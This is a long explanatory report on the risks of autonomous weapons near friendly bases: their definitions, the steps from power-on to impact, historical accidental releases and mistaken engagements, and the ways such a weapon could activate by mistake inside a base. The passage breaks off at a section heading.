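# Friendly fire and accidental release: the risks of autonomous weapons near friendly bases

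## What can go wrong, and with which weapons?

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles and other projectiles that arrive too fast for a crew to react. Many are at or near military bases, close to the force's own aircraft, vehicles and people. These weapons can fail by staying inactive during an attack, or by activating, releasing a munition or firing on their own side when no attack is under way.

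A failure to act occurs when a weapon does not detect, identify or engage a real threat in time. For example, a hostile drone might fly low over the fence of an air base at night. The radar of an automatic gun beside the runway picks up a faint return, but the software classes it as a bird and the gun does not move. Activation inside a base occurs when a weapon enters a state in which it can engage targets during storage, servicing or testing, or while it stands among friendly forces. For example, a technician could switch on an armed drone in a hangar for a routine check, and a wrong setting could put its software into the state meant for enemy territory, so that the drone begins to search the hangar for targets.

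Preventing one failure can easily make the other more likely, because every lock that keeps the drone harmless in its hangar must open correctly when the attack comes. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on these weapons, addresses this conflict in its glossary. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, not as reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

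### Which weapons count as autonomous

The American directive sorts weapons by who picks the target. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator watches and can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank objects, time the shot, and steer the munition.

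Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. That is hard to ensure near a friendly base, because the force's own trucks and aircraft may be in view too.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same test. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one in which sensor readings trigger the strike when they match a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC pointed out in a 2021 position paper that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous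 weapons, while the American directive leaves them out. A weapon does not qualify if its only autonomy is in navigation or in holding a lock on a target that a person has already picked.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No new version was publicly known by early October, so the definitions above are from the 2023 version.

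### From power-on to impact

Most weapons near a base go through seven steps between when someone switches them on and when their warheads explode, though some designs merge steps or change their order.

First, the computers, sensors and firing circuits receive power. The software then enters a mode, such as maintenance, training, standby or live engagement. Depending on the live mode, the operator either has to approve each shot or can only veto it. At this stage the commander's standing orders also become settings. Weapons control status determines when air defenders may fire. Under "hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order, under "tight" only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "free" at anything they have not identified as friendly. The engagement zone sets the area and period in which the weapon may attack, and a no-fire zone sets those in which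 it may not.

A sensor then detects an object by picking it out of the background. To identify it, the software compares its speed, shape, heat or radar return with stored profiles. Air defences can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal that friendly craft answer in code. A craft that does not answer may still be friendly, because its transponder may be broken or switched off.

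Arming, the fifth step, makes the gun or launcher able to fire. Interlocks are devices or software checks that block firing until a stated condition is met, such as an aircraft having left the ground. At release, the gun fires, the rocket motor ignites or the rack lets go of the bomb. Fuzing comes last and happens inside the munition. A safe-and-arm device keeps the explosive train, the chain of charges that leads to the main one, interrupted until it senses a launch. The fuze can then set off the warhead on contact, near the target or after a delay.

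| Step | How a failure to act enters | How unwanted activation or fire enters |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The battery is flat, or the crew has shut the weapon down | Someone powers up a loaded weapon for a check |
| Mode | The weapon stays in standby or training | The software goes live in the hangar |
| Detection | A small, low target is lost in clutter | The sensor reports an object that does not exist |
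| Identification | A threat passes for a bird or a friend | A friendly aircraft passes for a threat |
| Arming | An interlock stays shut after its condition is met | An interlock opens early, or a technician has bypassed it |
| Release | The gun jams or the motor does not light | Stray current or a false command fires the weapon |
| Fuzing | The warhead does not explode | The warhead explodes at or near the launcher |

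The seven steps are not seven independent protections, because a single fault can disable several safeguards, or make several weapons fail, at once. This is called a common-cause failure. For example, a bad software update could put every drone in a hangar into the same wrong mode, and a false position reading could shift both the engagement zone and the no-fire zone.

The American directive has a single term, "unintended engagement", for force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term covers two mishaps with quite different causes. In an accidental release, nobody intends to launch anything, as when a technician tests a circuit on a parked drone and a rocket leaves its rail. In a mistaken engagement, the shot is deliberate but the target is wrong, as when a missile battery classifies a returning jet as a cruise missile and its crew or its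 software launches an interceptor. Better wiring might prevent the rocket launch but would not save the jet, since every circuit in the battery worked. If the battery were in standby while a real cruise missile flew past, that would be a failure to act.

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is harm that a force's weapons do to its own or allied people or equipment, whatever the cause. It can result from an accidental release or a mistaken engagement.

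### The weapons around a base

Most weapons that can pick their own targets are defensive. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that people supervise these weapons and intend them to fire autonomously only when an attack leaves no time for a human to respond. The ICRC described much the same practice in 2026: many of the weapons are fixed in place, a human operator can intervene in almost all of them, and they usually target missiles, other projectiles, radars and warships. It also warned that armed forces were loosening the limits on where and against what they use such weapons.

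The risk is clearest with close-in guns. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun built for ships, also has a land version that protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. In automatic mode, its computer searches for objects, tracks them and fires on those it classifies as threats. People choose the mode and the sectors of sky it covers, and they can stop the gun, but they have only seconds to do so when a shell is incoming.

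Missile batteries such as Patriot have a long range and can fire into airspace that friendly aircraft use. Their software classifies radar tracks as aircraft, cruise missiles or ballistic missiles, based on how the objects move and how they respond to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. In semi-automatic operation a person authorises each launch, while in automatic operation the system can launch unless a person stops it.

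A "counter-drone weapon" can be a jammer, gun, laser or small interceptor. How the work is split between software and people varies by product, but often software finds and tracks the drone and a person decides whether to fire. These weapons may soon reach American bases faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* covers a memorandum that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 28 September 2026 to shorten approvals. The memorandum instructs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. It does not change the existing rules on operational use.

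Sentry guns guard a fence or border. A turret such as the South Korean Super aEgis II can find and follow a person or vehicle with its cameras. The owner's settings determine whether it may also fire without approval, so the same turret can be remote-controlled at one site and autonomous at another.

Loitering munitions are drones that search for a target and crash into it. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of no other offensive weapon that could find and attack targets by itself. People set the search area, the flying time and the category of target beforehand, and the software picks the particular object. Israel's Harpy, an early example, homes in on radar emissions. A friendly base also has radars, so its safety from a Harpy depends heavily on where the drone searches and when it starts. Many newer drones are semi-autonomous. An operator picks the target and the software steers the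 last few seconds. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and it works even after jamming has cut the radio link.

Uncrewed combat aircraft carry munitions and return to base after each mission, so ground crews repeatedly load, refuel and repair them. Software flies the aircraft, while a person, often the pilot of a nearby crewed fighter, gives it tasks. An aircraft that flies entirely by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person selects each target. However, an electrical fault in its bomb rack can still release a bomb by accident.

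The U.S. Department of Defense requires senior review of autonomous weapons but exempts human-supervised ones that defend an installation against incoming materiel.

### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three people. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which relays a New York Times investigation of 24 August, operators launched the drone and about five others towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line, with no radio link back. On arrival the software selected a target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed and struck a wall.

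The deaths and some of the hardware are the best-established parts of the story. According to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, American journalists saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Both contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that sells for a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product.

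The claim that the drone picked its own target comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and investigators who examined wreckage. They pointed to the missing control antennas, but a drone without antennas could have followed a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita notes. Their better evidence is the terrain images and the code listing objects to attack, which they read from an unencrypted module.

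Accounts differ on where investigators found that module. Hindustan Times places it in the drone that struck on 6 July, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* refers to computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. If The Insider is right, investigators inferred how one drone behaved from the contents of others, which is reasonable but weaker evidence than a record of the flight itself. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such targeting killing civilians. According to Rzeczpospolita, she made this conditional on the findings being confirmed.

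Ukraine has tested a similar, fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, cited in Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*.

Base defenders who rely on jamming may fail to stop a drone that operates without a radio link, because there is no link to cut. A drone with last-mile autonomy can also have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that chooses its own target. The difference is in the software, which a guard or an armourer cannot see from outside.

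### The aircraft at Creech

On 18 September 2026 General Atomics, an American drone maker, delivered an FQ-42 Vengeance to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The FQ-42 is an uncrewed jet in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, under which the U.S. Air Force plans to fly such jets alongside crewed fighters. Defense Daily's *General Atomics Delivers FQ-42 CCA To Creech AFB For Flight Testing* reports that this was the company's first delivery there and that Anduril's rival FQ-44 Fury had already flown from the base. Hindustan Times reports that two aircraft had been received by late September and that the Air Force describes them as semi-autonomous.

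That label does not specify who would choose a target. General Atomics writes in *FQ-42 Vengeance Finds New Home at Creech Air Force Base* (2026) that its jets have flown semi-autonomously, autonomously and under the direction of fighter pilots, but these terms describe only how the jets fly. The FQ-42 went to Creech for test and evaluation. It has an internal weapons bay, but the company does not mention live munitions on board.

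*General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink expects at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, and thousands of autonomous one-way attack systems held by special operators. In July, Tan read current policy as not authorising any offensive, fully autonomous American weapon and knew of no report of one in use, though the Pentagon had not said so directly.

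## How have munitions been released by accident?

The best-known accidental releases involved ordinary weapons operated by people. Those accidents are still relevant to autonomous weapons, because uncrewed jets and loitering munitions have the same kinds of rocket motors, bomb racks, cables and firing circuits, and ground crews load and test them in much the same way. Investigators have traced most of the accidents to one or more of four causes: stray electrical energy, live weapons treated as training weapons, skipped steps in loading or maintenance, and unclear orders.

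### Stray electrical energy

On 29 July 1967 the American aircraft carrier USS Forrestal was off Vietnam, preparing its second strike of the day. More than 20 fuelled and armed aircraft stood close together near the stern. When the pilot of an F-4B Phantom fighter switched from an external power supply to the aircraft's own, a surge ignited the motor of an unguided 5-inch Zuni rocket in a pod under the wing. According to *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire*, a summary by the U.S. Naval Safety Command, the rocket crossed about 100 feet of deck and tore open the fuel tank of an A-4 Skyhawk attack aircraft.

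The rocket passed through the Skyhawk and fell into the sea without exploding, according to *The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire on United States Navy Shipboard Damage Control* (Stewart, 2004). The burning fuel and the bombs lying in it caused the damage. Cox (2017) explains in *H-008-6*, a short official history, that the ship had taken on bombs more than ten years old because newer ones had run short. The captain considered them a serious hazard, but throwing them overboard would have meant cancelling that day's mission. The deck's firefighters had trained with newer bombs and expected about ten minutes before any exploded. The first one went off after 94 seconds and killed almost the whole team. In all, 134 people died, 161 were injured, and the Navy lost 21 aircraft.

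Two safeguards should have kept the surge away from the rocket. A short cable, called the pigtail, connected the launcher to the aircraft, and a removable pin blocked the firing current. The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* reports that official instructions required crews to plug in the cable just before take-off. Most people took this to mean on the catapult, where a stray rocket would fly out to sea. Crews were supposed to leave the pin in until seconds before launch. To save time, they did both jobs while the aircraft were still parked. *In Compliance Magazine*, a trade publication on electrical engineering, describes a weapons loader who connected the cable and pulled the pin before engine start, while the pilot was in the cockpit and did not know the pin was out.

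These details come from magazines, but Naval Safety Command gives a broadly similar account. It lists design flaws in the launcher, waivers and improvised procedural changes made under combat pressure, and a chain of command that was too little involved in those changes. This was a common-cause failure, because the same hurry removed two protections, the cable and the pin, that had looked independent.

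Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA-59)* reports that the final investigation found a stray electrical signal in the rocket's motor circuit. Some later writers blamed the ship's radar for the current, but In Compliance Magazine's *Was it the Radar?* rejects that theory as contrary to the Navy's record.

Afterwards the Navy taught every sailor to fight fires, fitted flight decks with systems that spread water or foam, and set up a board to review the safety of weapons containing explosives. Stewart found that the Navy carried out most of the investigators' damage-control proposals, except those that clashed with its culture and staffing habits. Most of these measures limit the harm after a release, and they did not prevent another ignition in January 1969, when hot exhaust from a badly placed aircraft starter set off another Zuni on the carrier USS Enterprise. The explosions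 killed 28 people and injured 314. Cox credits the lessons of the Forrestal and the absence of old bombs with keeping the toll from being higher.

The Danish frigate Peder Skram's launch of a Harpoon anti-ship missile on 6 September 1982 is harder to classify. It happened during what navalhistory.dk, a website on Danish naval history, describes as a functional test of the ship's missile systems. The missile came down among summer cottages at Lumsås, on the northwestern tip of Zealand. NZPA's *Harpoon 'hit' in Zealand*, a news agency report from the next day, relayed an official statement that the missile had hit one cottage directly and that a second had burned down. Officials believed both were empty. Caravans and tents stood about 250 metres away, and nobody reported any injuries there.

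The officer responsible for the firing system denied launching the missile, and people argued long afterwards about whether he or the equipment was at fault. In a debate recorded in Folketingstidende, the official report of the Danish parliament, a Social Democratic speaker complained that many details of the "hovsa-missil" (roughly, the "oops missile") left members deeply unsure. As a safeguard, the government chose to disconnect the missile cables so that neither a mistaken command nor a faulty circuit could set off the motor. The ship then could not fire its missiles until someone reconnected the cables.

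Denmark had a second Harpoon incident in April 2024. The War Zone's *Harpoon Missile Malfunction On Danish Frigate Closes Part Of Baltic Strait* reports that the booster, the motor that launches the missile from the ship, activated on a live missile while another frigate was in port. The missile did not fly, but the authorities closed part of the strait as a precaution.

### A live weapon treated as a training one

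On 1 July 2016 a Taiwanese navy corvette launched a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, from its berth near Kaohsiung while the crew prepared for an inspection. The missile went through a fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three crew members, according to Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident*, a Taipei Times report on the defence ministry's findings.

Taiwan's Control Yuan, a state body that investigates official misconduct, later published a fuller account. The corvette carried four missiles, and the crew had fitted training simulators to two of them. Before the console could complete a launch sequence, someone also had to plug in a separate firing connector at each missile. The maintenance instructions forbade connecting a live missile for a test unless it was truly necessary. Even then, a supervisor had to be present and the console had to be in test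 mode. The crew plugged in four connectors, two at the simulators and two at live missiles.

The crew nearly corrected the mistake when the console display malfunctioned and the chief petty officer in charge ordered the connectors removed. A sailor left them in the radar room, where a petty officer found them and, with no supervisor watching, plugged all four back in. Once the display was working, the chief told him to enter two simulated targets and wait for the inspectors. The chief then went to report the repair and get a drink of water. He was away for five to seven minutes, according to a court ruling reported by Liberty Times.

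The console was still in combat mode when the petty officer, alone at the controls, practised the launch procedure. He chose an option that makes several missiles arrive at the same moment, and the system automatically assigned missiles 1 and 3. Central News Agency (2016) reported that both received the order to fire, but a simulator stopped missile 1. Missile 3 had no simulator and left the ship.

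In Chen's report, the navy's chief of staff initially said that the petty officer had connected four plugs instead of two, that his supervisor had misunderstood ambiguous orders, and that the petty officer had then hit the launch button by accident. The Control Yuan later found that the ship had connected live missiles at earlier inspections and no examiner had objected. Ten of the class's 12 ships had drawn two connectors for such inspections, and the other two had drawn four or five. Until 2013 the examiners' score sheet had specified simulators and training mode, but later revisions dropped that wording. The navy had been installing the missile on these ships for almost six years without writing a drill manual for it.

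The inspection should not have taken place. The corvette's captain had been in command for less than the required three months, so a staff officer had removed the ship from the schedule. The approved list of 40 units left out the corvette, but an attachment to the letter sent to the inspectors still included it. The petty officer had slept for about four hours. The Control Yuan held 83 sessions of questioning in its investigation, and its account is more convincing than the navy's first one because it explains why nobody on board saw anything odd in connecting a live missile.

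The missile did have some autonomy after launch. It flew for about two minutes and then searched for a target by itself, according to the ruling reported in Liberty Times. A self-destruct device might have ended the flight, but the navy fitted these only for formal exercises, Liberty Times reported. The missile therefore had no such device during the harbour inspection, when nobody expected it to fly.

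Within four weeks Taiwan's navy had added a drill to its manual and barred crews from using simulators and firing connectors separately. It also promised to redesign the system. In 2018 the Ministry of National Defense relayed a navy statement that 1 July was now the navy's annual "Review Day".

A Spanish fighter pilot made a similar mistake in the air on 7 August 2018, when he fired an AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over southern Estonia during a practice flight with French jets. His Eurofighter belonged to NATO's Baltic air-policing mission, whose pilots need live missiles in case a real intruder appears. Search teams never found the missile, and nobody reported any harm. Spain attributed the launch to human error, and Estonia temporarily suspended such exercises in its airspace. The public accounts do not describe the cockpit settings well enough to show which safeguard failed.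 When a pilot carries live missiles on a practice flight, the main barriers to a launch are his own actions and the switches.

### Steps skipped during loading or maintenance

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile crossed into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. The Indian government initially blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. That August, after a court of inquiry, the air force announced that three officers had deviated from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them.

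When one of the dismissed officers went to the Delhi High Court, the air force told the court that the crew had left the combat connectors of live missiles attached to the launcher's junction box. If that account is right, the missile was in much the same state as the one in Taiwan, with a cable attached that should have been disconnected, so a command given during routine work could reach the motor. The officer disputed his share of the blame, and the inquiry's full report is not public. India's defence minister promised parliament a review of the procedures for operating, maintaining and inspecting such missiles.

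In a much older case, on 11 March 1958, an American B-47 bomber was carrying a nuclear bomb without its nuclear core installed. Crews left the bomb's locking pin disengaged during take-off so that they could drop the weapon in an emergency, then re-engaged it once they were in the air. This time the pin would not engage. According to one later account, the loading crew had already had trouble with it on the ground. The bombardier climbed into the bomb bay to investigate, reached up for a handhold and grabbed the emergency release by mistake.

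The bomb broke through the bay doors and fell on Mars Bluff, South Carolina, where its conventional explosives detonated beside a family's house, injuring six people. A nuclear explosion was impossible because the core was elsewhere on the aircraft. The pin was deliberately left unlocked so that the crew could release the bomb quickly if an engine failed, and they accepted that a mistake could also release it during those minutes.

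### Unclear orders

Just after midnight on 2 October 1992, the carrier USS Saratoga fired two Sea Sparrow missiles at the Turkish destroyer Muavenet during a NATO exercise in the Aegean. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, which draws on the Navy's court of inquiry, describes the events almost minute by minute.

At about 20:30 an officer in the ship's combat direction centre planned a simulated attack on three ships that were playing the enemy. Nobody briefed the missile crew, and about three hours later a supervisor woke them and told them to hurry to their stations. One thought at first that it was a drill, but they had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night. The operator who was to pass target information from the centre to the missile mount also arrived without a briefing. His headset was missing, and finding another took about five minutes.

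At 23:53 the operator asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. The two officers who approved the request did not understand that, to him and the crew in the mount, those words meant preparing for real fire. One of the sailors in the mount then asked whether this was the real thing, and the operator said it was without checking with the officers. A sailor set the launcher's switches to "arm" and turned its safety plugs to "operate". Shortly after 00:04 the missiles launched, and 17 seconds later they struck the Muavenet's bridge. They killed five people, including the captain, and seriously injured 13.

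The officers wanted a simulation, so for them this was an accidental release. The sailor who pressed the button thought he was firing at an enemy, so his act resembled a mistaken engagement. The court of inquiry did not blame him. His only link to the centre was the operator, and he could not tell for himself whether the ship on his display was hostile. None of the physical safeguards failed. The crew opened each one in the proper order because they believed they had been told to.

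One inspector had ranked the Saratoga's combat direction centre first among the carriers he had seen, but the ship had no checklist for simulated missile attacks and no agreed wording to distinguish a drill from a real engagement. Naval Safety Command adds that one of the ship's jets had shot down a U.S. Air Force aircraft in an exercise five years earlier, again largely because of assumptions and informal communication.

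The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy Restricts Missile System* (1992) reports that the Navy's immediate response was to order the removal of certain parts needed to fire Sea Sparrows, although commanders could keep the system working where a ship needed it for self-defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Halts Missile Use in Wake of Turkish Deaths* reports that the Saratoga was expected to leave soon for waters off the Balkans, where the Navy would probably waive the restriction. The court later recommended standard phrases, a checklist for drills, orders repeated back word for word, and equipment that would let senior officers in the centre stop a launch. Naval Safety Command says the Navy has since upgraded the hardware and standardised the checklists, but still sees near misses with the same causes.

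### The bomber that broke apart

The accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, does not fit any of the four causes. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs leaked fuel, lost a wing and broke up in midair. Three of its eight crew members died. The forces of the breakup pulled out the rods that start a bomb's arming sequence in a deliberate drop. One bomb went through most of that sequence. Its parachute opened, its timers ran, and on landing it sent a firing signal. A switch that the crew had left on "safe" blocked the signal. The other bomb fell without a working parachute and broke apart on impact.

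Eight years later Parker Jones, a nuclear safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident and concluded that this single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. He also thought that an electrical short during the break-up could have bypassed the switch. Most of the bomb's other safeguards checked for signs of a drop, such as the pull on the rods and the fall through the air, and the break-up had produced those signs. Accidents like this led engineers to adopt stricter nuclear safety standards in later decades.

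### Which causes recur

Most of these accidents involved more than one cause.

| Accident | What started it | What else had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Bluff, 1958 | A bombardier grabbed the emergency release | The locking pin would not engage |
| Goldsboro, 1961 | The bomber broke up | The break-up imitated a deliberate drop |
| Forrestal, 1967 | An electrical surge | Crews connected the cable and pulled the pin early |
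| Peder Skram, 1982 | Disputed: operator or equipment | The missile was connected during a test |
| Saratoga, 1992 | Orders that did not mention a drill | No checklist and no common wording |
| Taiwan, 2016 | A practice launch in combat mode | Connectors on live missiles, no supervisor |
| Estonia, 2018 | Pilot error | Live missiles on a practice flight |
| BrahMos, 2022 | A launch during routine work | Combat connectors still attached, by the air force's account |

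Skipped or reordered steps appear most often in these accidents. On the Forrestal, in Taiwan and apparently in India, someone had completed the electrical path to a live weapon before anyone meant to fire it, so a surge, a practice command or a mistake at the console could launch it. This suggests that "stray electrical energy" is not an entirely separate cause, since the surge on the Forrestal would probably have been harmless with the cable unplugged or the pin in place.

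The same pattern explains why navies so often respond to these accidents by disconnecting or removing parts, as Denmark did with cables and the U.S. Navy did with firing parts. Both measures are simple, and a guard or inspector can see whether they have been done. But they take time, so crews under pressure will be tempted to make the connections early, as the Forrestal's crew did.

Hurry is also common in these accidents. The Forrestal was launching combat missions, the Taiwanese corvette was due to leave on patrol after its inspection, and the Saratoga's officers were rushing a half-asleep crew to their stations. Good past evaluations did little to prevent accidents. The Saratoga's centre had an excellent record, and the Taiwanese ship had passed earlier inspections while using the same dangerous practice.

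None of the eight releases required a weapon to choose a target. Autonomy makes more difference after the release. The Forrestal's unguided rocket flew straight and hit what was in front of it, whereas Taiwan's missile searched for a target. Automated aiming may also have contributed to the 2007 gun accident at Lohatla, South Africa, but the cause is disputed. Removing people from the launch sequence would have prevented the misunderstanding on the Saratoga, but it would also have removed the last person with a chance to stop the launch, a sailor who asked whether the attack was real and was wrongly told that it was.

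### Bombs released on purpose in the wrong place

On 6 March 2025 two South Korean KF-16 fighters dropped eight bombs on a village in Pocheon, several kilometres from the intended firing range. The bombs injured dozens of people. The air force found that the lead pilot had entered a wrong digit in the target's latitude and then missed several chances to check it. The second pilot had entered the right coordinates, but he was flying in formation and released his bombs when his leader did.

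Both pilots meant to drop their bombs, and both aircraft released them as designed. Safety pins and disconnected cables would have made no difference, because the crews would have removed the pins and connected the cables for a planned drop. The failure was in checking the numbers in the computer against the place on the map. The second aircraft had a correct setting, but this did little to help because its operator copied the other crew's action.

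The bombs that Russian aircraft have lost over Russia's own Belgorod region are harder to explain. On 20 April 2023 a bomb from a Russian Su-34 exploded in the city of Belgorod, and the defence ministry acknowledged what it called an abnormal release of an aviation munition. Many more cases followed after Russia began to turn old bombs into glide bombs, by fitting them with wings and guidance kits, and to release them towards Ukraine from inside Russian airspace. In July 2024 The Washington Post described an internal Russian document, obtained by Ukrainian intelligence, that listed at least 38 glide bombs found to have come down in the region in the previous year, most of them without exploding.

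A bomb can fall on Belgorod for at least two reasons. It may drop from the rack before the pilot intends, or the pilot may release it correctly and its wings or guidance may then fail. Only the first would be an accidental release. Analysts have often suspected the cheap conversion kits, which would point to the second. Russia has not published an investigation that separates the two, so the total of 38 cannot be used as a count of either.

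### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

A list of accidents cannot show how often they occur without a count of how many times crews loaded, tested and carried the same weapons safely. The Navy came closest to supplying such a figure in 1992, when, according to The Christian Science Monitor, the Sea Sparrow had gone 17 years without a similar incident. That figure does not include the number of missiles, drills or hours with the launcher switched on, so it might reflect either good safeguards or how rarely ships practised with live missiles.

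The cases that reach the public are also unusual. A U.S. Navy page titled *JAG Manual Investigations* lists about 40 inquiries into events from 1937 to 1993, including those on the Forrestal, the Enterprise and the Saratoga. The Navy selected records that people had requested or seemed likely to request. Most concern fires, collisions and losses of ships. If a rocket had accidentally fired from an aircraft on deck and fallen into the sea without harming anyone, few people outside the ship would have known to request the record.

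Secrecy hides serious cases as well as small ones. Jones wrote his review of Goldsboro in 1969, but it became public only in 2013. Countries also differ greatly in how much they publish. Taiwan released a long and unflattering investigation, India gave its explanation piecemeal, and Russia has said little about its glide bombs. A comparison of known accidents by country would therefore partly reflect how much each country discloses.

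Accounts of even well-documented accidents conflict. Cox notes that witnesses disagreed about which of two parked Skyhawks the Forrestal's rocket hit. For the Muavenet, Naval Safety Command gives 13 seriously injured, while Los Angeles Times' *Confusion Sparked Attack by Saratoga, Defense Sources Say* gives 15 injured and Military Wiki's *TCG Muavenet (DM 357)* gives 22, perhaps because they count lighter injuries differently. The wiki also claims that officers ignored two requests to clarify whether the launch order was part of the exercise. In Naval Safety Command's account, which is better sourced because it draws on the court of inquiry, the operator never asked them. The discrepancy affects the remedy because officers who ignore a question need different training from an operator who does not ask one.

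## How could an autonomous weapon activate inside a friendly base?

After it activates, a weapon must still find a target and fire before it hurts anyone. The danger depends largely on how many of these later steps the fault that activated it has already affected.

An autonomous weapon can activate inside a friendly base if someone selects the wrong mode, new software changes how it starts, it has the wrong position or time, or it receives a false command. It can also return to base after a mission without having switched back to a safe state.

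### Live mode in place of test mode

Technicians have to switch weapons on to check them, and a realistic check uses the same computer, cables and screens as combat. A technician might put the weapon in live mode by picking the wrong menu entry, or wrongly assume that the previous shift left it in test mode. In 2016, a Taiwanese corvette's console was in combat mode during a practice, but a petty officer still had to work through the launch procedure before the missile left. An autonomous weapon in live mode could launch without a person carrying out that procedure.

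Several other things must be true before anyone is harmed. The weapon must have live ammunition and a complete firing circuit. Its sensor must detect a person, vehicle or aircraft, and its software must mistake it for a target. The interlock that blocks fire outside the engagement zone must fail, unless the technicians have bypassed it for the test. If an operator supervises the weapon, they must also miss the chance to stop it. That could happen more easily in a workshop than in combat, because the technician may be working on the launcher while nobody watches the console.

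### An update that changes a default

A software update could make a weapon unsafe by changing a default, the setting used when nobody chooses one. Suppose a gun has always started in standby, but an update makes it restart in whatever mode it was in when it last lost power. If it lost power in live mode on a firing range, it will be live when a technician next connects the power in a workshop. An update could also make the software treat an empty engagement-zone file as "no limits" instead of "no permission to fire".

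Testers could miss such a change. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017), by an autonomy analyst on the U.S. Joint Staff, distinguishes verification, which checks that software meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that it operates as intended. If nobody wrote a requirement that the gun must start in standby, the new version can pass verification. Only a test under realistic workshop conditions would be likely to expose the problem.

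The crew would then have to overlook the mode on the display, which is plausible if the display has shown "standby" every morning for years. The gun would also have to be loaded, and the software would have to mistake a friendly object for a target. An update cannot load a gun or plug in a cable, so physical barriers still work after a faulty update, but the zone interlock may fail if it is part of the same software.

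### A wrong position or a wrong clock

A weapon with an engagement zone checks its position and the time against the limits the crew entered. Satellite receivers often lose their signal inside a hangar, and a badly designed system might keep using the last position it received, perhaps on a firing range. Someone can also type a wrong digit, as the South Korean pilot did before the bombing of Pocheon. A clock can reset when a technician changes a battery. If one computer uses local time and another uses universal time, the weapon may begin its attack period hours early.

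None of these errors puts a weapon into live mode, so they matter most for weapons that a crew has already prepared, such as drones waiting to launch with a mission loaded. If the weapon has a false position, the no-fire zone around the base would give little protection. For the weapon to cause harm, any interlock that does not rely on position or time, such as a switch that detects weight on the wheels, would also have to fail, and something nearby would have to match the target profile.

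A clock fault can also stop a weapon from firing when it is needed. Ding (2024) describes how a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. Army investigators blamed a timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A force that refused all updates for fear of a bad default setting would leave faults like this one in place.

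### A corrupted or forged command

Electrical interference or a failing cable can corrupt a message, so the weapon receives a different order from the one the operator sent. Designers usually add a check value that lets the receiver reject damaged messages. With that check, the weapon would accept a corrupted order only if the check failed to detect the damage.

An enemy might also forge an order or tamper with the software that interprets it. Hall warns that an attacker could take over a weapon's programming and make it act against its own forces. He adds that, unlike people, machines lack "a general frame of reference against which to measure faulty data". A soldier ordered to attack the fuel depot behind him, for example, would probably question the order.

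A forged order can work only if it reaches the weapon, passes as genuine, and arrives while the weapon accepts live orders. It may then be more dangerous than a random fault, because the software could open its interlocks one by one in the proper order, much as the Saratoga's crew did. Pins, unplugged cables and empty magazines would still prevent a shot, and an operator might too, unless the attacker had also blocked the stop command. A drone without a radio link, like those Russia reportedly sent to Zaporizhzhia, cannot receive a forged order in flight, but its operators cannot call it back either.

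### A return to base with a munition still armed

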